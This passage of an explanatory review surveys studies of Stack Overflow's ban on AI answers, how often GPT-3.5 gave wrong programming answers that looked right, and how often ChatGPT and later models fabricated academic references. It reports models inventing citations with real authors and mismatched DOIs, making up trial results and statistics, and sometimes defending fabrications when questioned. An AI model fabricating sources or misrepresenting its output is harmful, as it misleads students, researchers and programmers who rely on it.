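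The better answers are plausible evidence in the ban's favour. The published version of the study supports this finding with an experiment in which 440 participants worked harder to display their knowledge when the scenario restricted AI content. It is less certain that the ban caused the loss of questions. Subtracting Reddit's change removes ChatGPT's influence only if ChatGPT drew people away from both sites equally. Burtch, Lee and Chen found that ChatGPT reduced questions in communities with a weak social side but not in those with a strong one. Programmers go to Reddit partly for conversation, and a chatbot replaces conversation less well than it replaces a reference site. ChatGPT itself may therefore have caused at least part of the decline that the study attributes to the ban.

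The other sites in the network make a better comparison because only some of them banned AI answers. Wang and Zheng (2024), in *Can Banning AI-generated Content Save User-Generated Q&A Platforms?*, used the sites without bans to estimate how the others would have developed without one. They found that bans reduced the number and quality of questions and answers, and that fewer questions were resolved. They suggest that people partly replaced the missing AI answers with human ones that were worse on average, and that these poorer answers discouraged people from asking questions.

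In *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, Ma, He and colleagues (2026) studied the same natural experiment and reached nearly the opposite conclusion about questions. They followed the network from 30 November 2022 to 8 April 2023, matching 15 of the 18 sites with bans to 85 similar sites without one. On average, a ban raised the number of questions by 13%, while the number of answers per question stayed the same. The share of questions that received an accepted answer within eight hours fell by 3.3 percentage points from about 17%, a relative drop of roughly one fifth.

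Ma and colleagues repeated the analysis with an estimator designed for policies that start at different times in different places. They also ran it separately for STEM sites (science and technology) and the rest. Asterisks in the table mark statistically significant results at the 5% level.

| Sites | Questions, main method | Questions, alternative method | Quick accepted answers, main method | Quick accepted answers, alternative method |
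|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | +13%* | +7% | −3.3 points* | −2.3 points |
| STEM | +6% | 0% | −0.7 points | +3.8 points |
| Non-STEM | +22%* | +17%* | −6.7 points* | −11.4 points* |

The average for all sites is fragile because it loses its significance under the alternative method, but the result for non-STEM sites holds up under both methods. For STEM sites, the lack of a significant effect doesn't rule out a real one. The uncertainty around the main estimate for questions runs from a fall of about 9% to a rise of about 24%, a range that includes changes moderators would care about.

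Ma and colleagues explain the pattern by how well ChatGPT did on different subjects. They gave it 1,612 questions from across the network and had two people with graduate-level training rate the reliability of its answers from 1 to 5, using the accepted human answers as a guide. The average rating was 3.4. After a ban, questions increased on the sites where ChatGPT scored badly, and quick solutions became less common on the sites where it scored well. This fits the idea that a ban does more harm where the banned answers were good.

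However, the AI answers that Ma and colleagues detected seem too few to explain the slowdown. They ran a detection program over the 230,000 answers in their sample and classed 3.6% as AI-written. The sites received about one answer per question, so 100 questions would have attracted around four AI answers. For a ban to remove 3.3 quick solutions per 100 questions just by removing those answers, nearly all of them would have had to be quick, accepted and the only good answer available. Either the detector missed most of the AI answers, which is possible because the researchers counted only those it rated above 90% likely, or most of the slowdown has another cause. The researchers suggest that questions became harder and so took longer to answer, since those on non-STEM sites grew longer and more subjective after a ban.

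The detector is more useful for comparing sites. The share of answers it flagged fell sharply on sites with bans and rose slightly on the others. If it wrongly flagged human answers at a steady rate, those errors couldn't explain the difference, because they would affect both groups alike. So the bans probably reduced AI content, though they didn't eliminate it, and some people may have learned to disguise their AI answers.

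Ma and colleagues' results also provide very little evidence about Stack Overflow itself. The busiest site in their matched sample received about 525 questions in its busiest week, far too few for it to be Stack Overflow, which had taken in thousands of ChatGPT answers within days. According to Ma and colleagues, Stack Overflow dominates the data in Wang and Zheng's study, which may be why the two studies disagree. If so, Wang and Zheng's results mostly describe programmers, who had a strong alternative in ChatGPT, while Ma and colleagues' results mostly describe small sites where people often wanted a human opinion.

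Several of these researchers would prefer a partial ban. According to a summary from the University of Florida's Warrington College of Business, Shan and Qiu found that users took part less when they relied too heavily on AI, and they recommend allowing moderate use. Ma and colleagues suggest labelling simple questions as open to AI answers and reserving complicated ones for people. Either policy might have suited the smaller sites. But in December 2022, either one would have required Stack Overflow's moderators to know which questions ChatGPT could answer reliably, a week after its release.

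## How often were its programming answers wrong, and could programmers tell?

Stack Overflow's moderators had given no figures to support their claims that ChatGPT's answers were often wrong and looked right. Four researchers at Purdue University tested both claims in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, posted in 2023 (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2024). They had ChatGPT answer 517 questions from the site, checked the answers sentence by sentence, and asked 12 programmers to judge a few of them.

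### How the researchers counted errors

The researchers took Stack Overflow's public data from March 2023, ranked the questions by views, and drew roughly equal numbers from the top 10%, the middle and the bottom 10%. Questions in the top group averaged about 28,750 views, and those in the bottom group averaged 42. The researchers also balanced the sample by age, with 266 questions from before ChatGPT's release and 251 from after it, and by type, with conceptual, how-to and debugging questions. In a debugging question, someone posts faulty code and asks what is wrong with it.

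Two of the researchers pasted each question's title, text and tags into the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. They opened a new chat each time, kept the first answer and asked no follow-up questions. They then labelled the errors in each answer by comparing it with the answer the asker had accepted on Stack Overflow, and with documentation, tutorials and blog posts. They often disagreed at first, so they rewrote their definitions until their agreement score rose from 0.45 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They then split the remaining answers between them, so most answers had only one labeller.

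An answer counted as correct only if nothing in it was wrong. By this test, 52% of the answers were incorrect, with a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. The researchers also found 77% of the answers verbose because they contained repetition, unnecessary background or irrelevant material.

An answer can contain an error and still give a programmer working code, so the 52% of answers with errors includes some that were only partly wrong as well as some that were wrong nearly all the way through. In one of the study's examples, a programmer asked which of three ways to check that a JavaScript variable exists was best. The accepted answer named one and showed it in a few lines. ChatGPT discussed all three at length, and Kabir and colleagues print its answer as an example of verbosity. ChatGPT also wrote that the first check passes for zero and for empty text, which is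 false and contradicts what it had just written. But it called the right method more precise than the first, so a reader could still have taken working code from its answer.

### What was wrong with the answers

Of the incorrect answers, 54% had a conceptual error, meaning ChatGPT had misunderstood the question. For instance, someone asked why the upload box on a web page wasn't working, and ChatGPT gave advice about file paths. Factual errors appeared in 36%, faulty code in 28% and wrong terminology in 12%. The percentages add up to more than 100% because some answers had more than one kind of error.

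Most fabrications fall under factual errors, which include links that never worked and false claims about what a function does. About a fifth of the 517 answers had a factual error. Some of the faulty code also called functions or libraries that don't exist. But ChatGPT misread programming questions more often than it made something up.

The code errors support the moderators' claim that the answers looked right. Only 2% were syntax errors, which break the grammar of the programming language and which a computer usually reports at once. Wrong logic accounted for 48%, and the wrong function or library for 39%. Code with wrong logic often runs, as in the earlier example of removing duplicates from a list.

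One beginner's C++ program asked the user for a position in a list of ten numbers, numbered 0 to 9, and a new value to put there. It was supposed to store the value if the position was valid and exit if it wasn't. The programmer had written the test for a valid position as "at least 0 *or* less than 10" when it needed "and". Every number passes that test, so entering 12 made the program write outside the list. ChatGPT blamed the test for an invalid position, "less than 0 *or* at least 10", which was correct, and advised changing its "or" to "and". No number is both below 0 and at least 10, so this change would have kept the bug and disabled the exit. ChatGPT remarked that the new condition was "not possible" but still offered it as the fix.

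### Which questions it got wrong

ChatGPT got 58% of new questions wrong, compared with 47% of old ones. It also got 58% of the least viewed questions wrong, compared with 45% of the most viewed. Both differences were statistically significant. Error rates varied little by question type, from 52% to 55%.

Kabir and colleagues think that ChatGPT did better where its training data contained more about the subject. This is plausible, and *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) suggests the same about two later models, since much of their score on Stack Overflow questions probably came from having seen those questions in training. But new questions may also be harder, because people with a common problem can find an old answer and, after November 2022, could ask ChatGPT instead of posting.

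The figure for new questions matters most for the moderators, since people were pasting those into ChatGPT. Using the previous section's made-up times, half the answers had to be right for checking them to save the volunteers any work. If only 42% were fully correct, they fell just short of that.

### How good were the human answers?

Kabir and colleagues did not label the human answers the same way, so there is no human error rate to compare with the 52%. Human answers contain errors too. *Can ChatGPT replace StackOverflow?* (2023) cites earlier research that found misused functions or libraries in 31% of the code examples in Stack Overflow answers. Acceptance isn't a very reliable sign of quality either. In an experiment reported in *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026), people read questions with two answers each and picked the one they thought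 was better. Their choice matched the site's in 66% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

A ChatGPT answer can also differ from the accepted one and still be right. *ChatGPT vs LLaMA* (Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh, 2024) used a program to score how similar ChatGPT's answers to 768 questions were to the accepted ones. In one case both answers correctly said that a certain kind of PDF export was impossible, but ChatGPT added some alternatives, and the pair scored only 0.10, where 1 means identical. Kabir and colleagues recorded inconsistency separately from error, so an answer didn't count as wrong just because it differed from the human one. They found 78% of the answers inconsistent with the human ones, far more than they found incorrect.

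### Other tests from the same period

In *An Analysis of the Automatic Bug Fixing Performance of ChatGPT*, Sobania, Hanna and colleagues (2023) tested later versions of ChatGPT than the one the moderators had dealt with. They gave the versions of 15 December 2022 and 9 January 2023 a set of 40 short Python programs, each with a known bug, and asked ChatGPT four times whether each program had a bug and how to fix it. ChatGPT found the fix at least once for 19 of the 40, about as many as specialised repair programs based on deep learning. But it succeeded all four times on only two programs, and the successes in the study's table add up to 32 out of 160 attempts, or 20%.

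The other 80% were not all false answers. ChatGPT's most common reply was to ask for more information, which is reasonable when nobody has said what the program should do. Sobania and colleagues also did not count working rewrites that didn't identify the bug. But the second most common reply was that the code seemed fine. ChatGPT said this about a function for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which replaced the first number with the remainder after dividing it by the second, then called itself. Given 4 and 5, the function gets a remainder of 4, so it calls itself with 4 and 5 forever. When the researchers supplied this failing example, ChatGPT explained the fault and fixed it. With one such hint where needed, it solved 31 of the 40 problems. Someone who pastes a stranger's question into ChatGPT and posts the reply untested has no failing example to give it.

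A study led by a different Kabir was much more favourable. In *An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance*, Kabir, Hassan and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT's answers to 130 Stack Overflow questions about Java with the accepted or most popular human answers. They judged ChatGPT's answer better for 97 questions and found none of its answers fundamentally wrong.

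The choice of questions probably explains part of the gap. Programmers had cited all 130 discussions in their own projects, so these were useful, well-known questions of the kind ChatGPT handled best. The criteria also differed, covering relevance, readability, comprehensiveness, informativeness and how easily one could reuse the code. An otherwise helpful answer with a small error would fail the Purdue test but might still do well here. When Kabir, Hassan and colleagues had ChatGPT revise real Java files instead and compared the results with the developers' own revisions, it succeeded in only 22 of 48 cases. Revising a file is harder than answering a question, but readers are also less likely to miss a failure because of good prose.

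### Could programmers tell?

The Purdue user study had 12 participants, 11 students and one professional engineer, with three to eight years of programming experience. For each question they saw one answer by ChatGPT and one by a human, in the same format and in random order. They rated both and chose the one they preferred. They could run the code and search the web, but they couldn't look at Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. Each had 20 minutes and finished about five of the eight questions, or roughly two minutes per answer.

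The programmers failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time, only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing. They did rate the human answers as more correct, though, giving them an average of 4.4 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.2 for ChatGPT's.

Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were incorrect. That figure is high partly because Kabir and colleagues chose eight questions of which ChatGPT got five wrong, so a person who ignored correctness entirely would have preferred a wrong answer in about 63% of these cases. Participants preferred ChatGPT only about 20 times in the whole study, so the gap between 63% and 77% is about three answers. Still, if they had been good at spotting errors, they should have preferred ChatGPT mainly when it was right, and the figure should have been well below 63%.

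In interviews, seven of the 12 said that ChatGPT's logical explanations and thorough, readable solutions had made them believe wrong answers. Six blamed their own lack of expertise. The researchers found no significant link between a participant's familiarity with a topic and overlooking errors, but a study this small could easily have missed one. Participants had most trouble with answers they couldn't check quickly, such as those that meant running code or reading long documentation. In explaining their preferences, ten named correctness as a factor, while four liked ChatGPT's polite and well-structured language. One said, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something".

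The researchers also compared the wording of 2,000 ChatGPT answers with that of the human ones. ChatGPT used about 10% fewer tentative words such as "perhaps", but no more words of certainty such as "always", so its confident tone came more from leaving out doubts than from insisting that it was right. Its readers therefore saw fewer phrases like "I guess", which give a programmer reason to test the code. Human answers also warned more often about a solution's side effects.

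Kabir, Hassan and colleagues found a stronger preference for ChatGPT. They showed 30 Java developers, most with only one or two years' experience in the language, pairs of answers without saying where they came from, and the developers preferred ChatGPT's in 68% of 300 comparisons. Their preferences correlated strongly with how readable and informative they found an answer (about 0.7), but only weakly with whether they thought ChatGPT's answer was correct (0.26). The researchers point out that most of the answers may have been correct, in which case correctness could not have affected many of the choices. That is a fair caution, but relying on how readable and informative an answer seems would do harm on questions where half the answers are wrong.

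Neither experiment reproduces ordinary use. The Purdue participants were short of time, which probably made them miss more errors. But they knew they were supposed to look for errors, and they had a human answer for comparison, which four of them said they used. Someone using ChatGPT alone has neither advantage. The moderators' second claim therefore has decent support, but the 39% is a rough figure from a very small group.

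### How far coding models have moved

These results are for GPT-3.5. Kabir and colleagues gave its successor, GPT-4, 21 of the questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, and GPT-4 answered six correctly. If GPT-4 had also correctly answered every question that GPT-3.5 got right, its error rate on the full sample would have been about 37%, but the researchers didn't test that.

Models have since become far better at writing code that works. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, and a model solves one by changing the project's code so that it passes a set of tests. On 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 97%, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). That score probably overstates the model's ability. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported that many of the tests reject correct solutions and that models may have learned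 solutions in training. Code can also pass the tests without being good. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the research organisation METR had four maintainers of these projects review PRs (pull requests, or proposed changes to a project's code) that had passed, and many would not have been accepted.

Explaining code to a person is closer to what ChatGPT did for Stack Overflow's users, and models have done less well at it. In *RubberDuckBench*, Mohammed, Ayad and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models 15 questions about particular lines in real projects. The best, among them GPT-5, earned just under 70% of the points, and none answered more than two questions completely correctly in every trial. On average, 58% of the responses contained at least one false statement. That is a strict test, but many answers from models much stronger than GPT-3.5 failed it. The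 figure isn't directly comparable with the 52% for GPT-3.5, because the questions were harder than most on Stack Overflow and the leading models date from 2025.

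## How many of its academic references did not exist?

A reference is easier to check than a programming answer, even for someone who doesn't know the subject. In the spring of 2023, several research groups, most of them in medicine, asked ChatGPT for references and looked up every one.

### How to check a reference

For *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) searched for each cited work in Google, Google Scholar, Amazon, the medical index PubMed, the library catalogue WorldCat and several other places. They counted a reference as real if they found a work whose title and authors matched or nearly matched. If they found nothing, they browsed the journal volume and issue that ChatGPT had given and searched the publisher's website. They called the reference fabricated only if these checks also failed. An article with the right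 title and authors but the wrong journal still counted as real, with a citation error.

*High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content* (Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues, 2023) includes a ChatGPT answer with two fabricated references. Another reference in that answer has the right authors, title and journal, but the wrong year, volume, pages and PubMed number.

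Citation errors need a separate count because people make them too. Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite earlier research that found inaccuracies in 4% to 48% of the references in peer-reviewed journals. A single total of "wrong references" would combine these familiar mistakes with the much stranger problem of nonexistent references.

Some references are partly real. Moskatel and Zhang (2023), in *The utility of ChatGPT in the assessment of literature*, checked 115 references about migraine drugs and found 33 correctly cited papers and 76 that didn't exist. They counted the other six separately, because these had the titles of real papers but invented details such as the authors, journal and year. At least some of the six would count as fabricated under Walters and Wilder's rule, which requires the authors to match as well.

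### The first counts

Walters and Wilder found six earlier studies that had systematically counted fabricated references. Wagner and Ertl-Wagner asked ChatGPT 88 questions about radiology, and Hueber and Kleyer tested it on rheumatology. Gravel and colleagues, Athaluri and colleagues, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues covered other medical subjects. Day tested ChatGPT on geography.

| Study | Field | ChatGPT version, as listed | Papers or answers | References | Fabricated |
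|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Geography | 3.5 | 5 | 18 | 94% |
| Gravel and colleagues | Medicine | 3.5 | 20 | 59 | 69% |
| Wagner and Ertl-Wagner | Medicine | 3 | 88 | 343 | 64% |
| Hueber and Kleyer | Medicine | 4? | 3 | 19 | 58% |
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues | Medicine | 3.5 | 30 | 115 | 47% |
| Athaluri and colleagues | Medicine | 3 | 50 | 178 | 17% |
| All six | | | | 732 | 51% |

The overall figure of 51% depends heavily on the radiology study, which supplied almost half of the references. If each study counts equally, the average is 58%. The lowest rate, 17%, covers only journal articles, and Walters and Wilder think it could be as high as 23% if book chapters and websites are included. The "3" in two rows probably means GPT-3.5, which ChatGPT used from its launch.

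Day's figure of 94% comes from 17 fabricated references out of 18. With a sample that small, chance alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 73% to nearly 100%. Even that range is too narrow, because the 18 references came from only five papers. If ChatGPT was unreliable on the subject of one paper, several of that paper's references would probably be fabricated.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same essays

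Walters and Wilder's own study was larger and better designed than most of these. In the first week of April 2023, they had both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write a paper on each of 42 topics typical of first-year university essays, such as the health effects of e-cigarettes, the original purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit on the British economy. For each paper, they told the model to act as an academic researcher and write roughly 2,000 words, with a bibliography of at least five scholarly sources.

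The 84 papers contained 636 references, all at least broadly relevant to the topic. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its 222 references, and GPT-4 fabricated 18% of its 414. None of the papers was longer than 1,400 words, and 12 of GPT-3.5's had fewer than five references.

| Kind of work | Fabricated by GPT-3.5 | Fabricated by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 73% of 128 | 18% of 255 |
| Books | 23% of 78 | 8% of 126 |
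| Book chapters | 70% of 10 | 70% of 23 |
| Websites | 50% of 6 | 10% of 10 |
| All | 55% of 222 | 18% of 414 |

Most of GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 came from articles. GPT-3.5's references to books were already fairly reliable, perhaps because an essay topic has a few famous books and thousands of articles. References to chapters didn't improve at all, though there were too few to say much. ChatGPT had invented the book as well as the chapter in 57% of GPT-3.5's fabricated chapter references and 19% of GPT-4's.

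Of the real references, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had substantive errors, meaning mistakes that could make the work harder to find. Errors in numbers were the most common. Among real articles and chapters, 34% of GPT-3.5's references and 13% of GPT-4's had an incorrect volume, issue or page number. Some of the wrong dates were nearly harmless, because ChatGPT had given the year an older work went online instead of the year it was published.

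A student who wants to copy a reference straight into an essay needs it to be both real and free of substantive errors. That share is the proportion of real references multiplied by the proportion of those without errors:

GPT-3.5: 101/222 × 0.57 ≈ 26%

GPT-4: 340/414 × 0.76 ≈ 62%

GPT-3.5 gave about five references per paper, of which one or two on average were usable as they stood. GPT-4 gave about ten, of which six were usable. But GPT-4 cost $20 a month, and people on the free version still had GPT-3.5 that August.

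### Why the rates differ so much

The model version clearly matters, since Walters and Wilder gave both models the same prompts in the same week, but how much it matters depends on the task. In *ChatGPT Hallucinates Non-existent Citations*, Buchanan, Hill and Shapoval (2024) tested both models on every topic in the *Journal of Economic Literature*'s classification of economics. More than 30% of GPT-3.5's references didn't exist. Buchanan's *GPT-4 Generates Fake Citations* reports that the figure for GPT-4 was still over 20%.

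Differences in definition may explain the most alarming figure of the period. *Accuracy of Chatbots in Citing Journal Articles* (Chen and Chen, 2023), a letter in JAMA Network Open, reported that 159 of GPT-3.5's 162 references (98%) were "fake", compared with 53 of GPT-4's 257 (21%). The questions were about learning health systems, which build research into routine medical care. Chen and Chen looked for each article in the journal and on Google Scholar, compared the title, authors, year, volume, issue and pages, and called the article fake if it failed this verification. Read literally, that rule counts a real article cited with one wrong page number as fake.

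Other studies show how much this could matter. If references with any error count as fake, Bhattacharyya and colleagues' figure for GPT-3.5 rises from 47% to 93%, close to Chen and Chen's 98%. But the same rule would raise Walters and Wilder's figure for GPT-4 from 18% to 38%, well above Chen and Chen's 21%. Perhaps Chen and Chen let small errors pass, in which case GPT-3.5 invented nearly everything it cited on their subject. The letter gives no separate count of citation errors, so it is safest to read the 98% as the share of references that failed the check, which may include real references with errors.

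Prompts affected citation errors too. Bhattacharyya and colleagues told ChatGPT to include each article's PubMed number, and more than 90% of these numbers were wrong. Only eight of the 61 real references it gave them, or 13%, were entirely correct. For Walters and Wilder, who didn't ask for PubMed numbers, the equivalent figure for GPT-3.5 was 57%. Bhattacharyya and colleagues thought accuracy might have been better without the PubMed requirement.

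The subject of the prompt strongly affected how often ChatGPT fabricated references. In the economics study, references became less reliable as the prompts became narrower. The broadest prompts asked for a summary of a whole category of economics, and the next level asked about a well-known topic, such as technological change in developing countries. The narrowest asked for an explanation of something specific, such as how the car industry was changing as the supply of electric vehicles rose. At that level, only 57% of GPT-4's references were real.

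However, the researchers changed more than the subject of the prompts. The narrowest prompts used "explain" instead of "summarize", and the example in Economist Writing Every Day's *New Paper with Evidence that ChatGPT Hallucinates Nonexistent Citations* (2023), a post on Buchanan's blog, also asks for a list with the author, year and journal of each paper. Some of the extra fabrications may have come from the form of the request.

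Moskatel and Zhang's migraine study doesn't have this problem, because only the name of the drug changed between prompts. They asked GPT-3.5 whether each of 47 drugs was effective in preventing migraine and added, "Give 3 citations if they exist." Fourteen of the drugs had either official US approval for this use or good evidence behind them. For these, 26 of the 42 papers ChatGPT cited (62%) were real. For the other drugs, 18 of 81 (22%) were real.

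The test also included five drugs that nobody had studied for migraine prevention. For acarbose, ChatGPT reported no evidence and cited nothing. For each of the other four, it cited three papers, and all 12 were fabricated. The phrase "if they exist" allowed ChatGPT to cite nothing, but it did so for only six of the 47 drugs. It cited exactly three papers for each of the others, so when it had one real study to cite, it seems to have made up the rest.

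Fabrication rates probably vary by academic field mostly because some questions have a much larger literature than others. In Bhattacharyya and colleagues' study, the rate ranged from 10% in immunology to 75% in lung medicine, although each specialty had only three short papers and about a dozen references. The rate was 66% for papers about healthcare disparities and about 35% for those about prevention or recent advances. *ChatGPT hallucinates fake but plausible scientific citations at a staggering rate* (Dolan, 2024) describes a study of psychology that found false-citation rates from 6% to 60%, depending on the subfield. These ranges within a single discipline are about as wide as the gaps between disciplines.

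### What made the inventions convincing

Fabricated references usually had real parts. In Walters and Wilder's study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each attributed only 2% of their fabricated articles to journals that don't exist. According to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), many of the fabrications in that study also combined real authors' names with invented titles. A reader who recognised the journal and the researcher had little reason to be suspicious.

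In Moskatel and Zhang's study, ChatGPT attributed 16 nonexistent papers to the journal *Headache* and listed the journal's editor-in-chief as first author of two. It also summarised some of the papers it had invented, including a clomipramine trial, supposedly published in *Cephalalgia* in 2000, in which 39 patients had fewer and milder migraines over 16 weeks. The invented trial contradicted the American Academy of Neurology's guidelines, which advise against using this drug to prevent migraine.

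ChatGPT could also cite fabricated papers in support of a true claim. It correctly said that atenolol is effective, but none of the three references it gave existed. Someone who checked the claim in a medical guideline would find it correct and might then trust the references too.

Many fabricated references came with a PubMed number or a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code for finding a publication online. Some of these codes belonged to other papers. The PubMed number on one invented report about the migraine drug erenumab leads to an article about COVID-19 and children with diabetes. Because the number itself is real, a reader has to open the record and compare the titles to catch the mismatch.

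GPT-3.5 included links in 18% of its fabricated references but only 5% of its real ones, so a reference with a link was more likely to be fabricated than one without. GPT-4 included links in 8% of both kinds.

Five of the 84 literature reviews that ChatGPT wrote for Walters and Wilder's study were presented as empirical research, with invented methods and results. One, by GPT-4, included made-up correlation coefficients and *p* values, which researchers use to judge whether a result could be due to chance.

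### What happened when users asked ChatGPT to confirm a reference

Walters and Wilder, citing five earlier publications, write that ChatGPT often gave wrong answers to questions such as "Is this citation correct?" or "Do you fabricate citations?" Bhattacharyya and colleagues also write that it tends to "double down" when users point out a mistake. Emsley and Davis had received apologies instead. Neither of the two 2023 studies reports how often ChatGPT defended a fabrication or how often it apologized.

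Chen and Chen asked ChatGPT why it had returned fake references, and it answered that its training data might be unreliable, or that it might be unable to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones. Like the apologies, this answer was just generated text, even though it sounds like a diagnosis.

ChatGPT rarely gave an unprompted warning that its references might not be real. One of the 42 papers GPT-3.5 wrote for Walters and Wilder stated that its references were samples "not meant to represent actual sources". Moskatel and Zhang saw no such warning in any of their conversations.

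### Did later models stop doing it?

Buchanan expected the problem to disappear quickly because fake references are easy to catch. Two years later, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*. In June 2025 they had it write six literature reviews, two on each of three mental disorders, with at least 20 references per review. For each disorder, one review was a general overview and the other covered digital treatments.

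GPT-4o fabricated 35 of its 176 references, or 20%. Of the 141 real ones, 77 (44% of all 176) contained no errors. These figures are no better than GPT-4's in 2023, but GPT-4o's test was harder. Linardon and colleagues asked for four times as many references, on more specialised subjects, and also counted wrong DOIs as errors.

The amount of existing research again made a difference. GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depression, which is heavily researched, compared with 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. For binge eating, it fabricated 46% of the references in the specialised review and 17% in the general one. But for body dysmorphic disorder the general review was slightly worse, at 32% compared with 24%, so a narrower prompt doesn't always lead to more fabrications. GPT-4o wrote only one review for each combination of disorder and review type,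 so a single bad run could also explain part of these differences.

DOIs were still a poor test of whether a reference was real. GPT-4o gave DOIs for 33 of the 35 fabricated references, and 21 of those DOIs led to real but unrelated articles. It also gave the wrong DOI for 38% of the real references that had one. Checking only whether a DOI worked would therefore let many fabrications through, while rejecting every mismatch would exclude many real works.

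Letting a model look works up on the web did not eliminate fake references. In Economist Writing Every Day's *Counting Hallucinations by Web-Enabled LLMs* (2025), Buchanan and her co-authors reported giving their economics prompts to GPT-4o with web search in April 2025. At least a third of its references weren't real. It also used sources such as the financial website Investopedia, even though the prompt asked for published papers.

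Newer models with search do much better if the user already knows which paper they want. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and author names for 931 real papers and asked for the full reference to each. The models invented only 1.8% of the details, but just 51% of the references were entirely correct. Missing details were the most common fault, at 10%. Accuracy was 93% for details of famous older papers and 65% for papers from 2025 and 2026, which suggests the models relied on what they had learned in training even when they could search.

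This experiment provides little evidence of how often the models would invent a paper, since Rao and Callison-Burch had supplied a real one. It does suggest a way to reduce citation errors. When the models had to correct their first attempt against a record that a separate program had fetched from a bibliographic database, the share of entirely correct references rose to 78%.

### Fabricated references in published papers

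Fabricated references have become a problem in the final versions of published articles, which a 2023 paper cited by Walters and Wilder had described as unlikely. In 2026, Naddaf and Quill reported in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* that an analysis by the journal *Nature* suggested tens of thousands of publications from 2025 might contain invalid references generated by AI. They describe how Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, learned from Google Scholar that a dental journal had cited him. He didn't recognise the reference, although its title resembled that of a preprint (a paper posted online before peer review) he had written in 2021.

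Two large studies have tried to measure the problem, using very different methods. One, by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues in *The Lancet*, audited almost 2.5 million biomedical papers. It found at least one fabricated reference in about one paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) gives the audit's total as 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

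In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 111 million references from three preprint collections (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles, and counted those whose titles matched nothing in large databases. Some references had failed to match even before ChatGPT, because of misprints or obscure sources, so the researchers used the earlier rate as a baseline and attributed the increase above it to AI. They didn't try to decide which individual references were fabricated.

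Suppose 1.5% of references matched nothing in 2021 and 1.9% matched nothing in 2025. The excess is 0.4 percentage points, so a million references from 2025 would contain about 4,000 fabrications, but there would be no way to tell which ones they were. By August 2025, the actual excess was 0.39% on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 146,932 fabricated references entered the four collections in 2025, assuming the trend continued to the end of the year.

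These rates are far below the 20% or more in the chatbot tests because most authors don't take their references from a chatbot, and some of those who do will check them. The two studies' rates for 2025 also differ. The *Lancet* figures work out at roughly one fabricated reference in 12,000, while Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central is about one in 370.

The *Lancet* audit probably missed most of the fabrications, so its figure is best treated as a minimum. Topaz and his colleagues could verify only references that had a DOI or PubMed number, about 97 million of the 126 million in the papers they audited. An invented work has no identifier of its own, so one would expect most of the fakes to be among the references they left out. Practical Neurology notes that they also didn't estimate how many fabrications they had missed among the references they did check.

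Zhao and colleagues' estimate may be too high if anything else made references harder to match after 2022. It may also be too low, because they checked only titles and would have missed a real title with false authors. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, found a reference with the correct title and conference, but every listed author was a prominent scholar who hadn't written the paper.

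There is decent evidence that AI caused much of the increase. The excess of unmatched references was larger in fields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing, and in individual papers with those signs. The timing fits less well, because researchers began using chatbots for writing in early 2023 but the steepest rise started only in mid-2024. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is when AI search tools and research assistants began to supply references automatically.

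Both studies found that most affected papers contain only a few fabrications. In the *Lancet* audit, 91% of them had one or two. Topaz told Retraction Watch that many of these were probably honest mistakes by authors who had used AI tools without checking the output. Zhao and colleagues also found that researchers with affected papers tended to have published much less than comparable researchers, 62% less on arXiv. People new to a field are less likely to notice that a cited paper doesn't exist.

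Fabricated references also appear in papers by AI specialists. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with at least one fabricated reference at three leading conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025. The share of papers affected rose from 0.28% to 2.59% in a year, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). At NeurIPS 2025, one of the main AI conferences, the detection company GPTZero identified 100 fabricated references in 53 accepted papers. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) notes that three to five expert reviewers had read each paper. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such cases, but its staff checked each one by hand.

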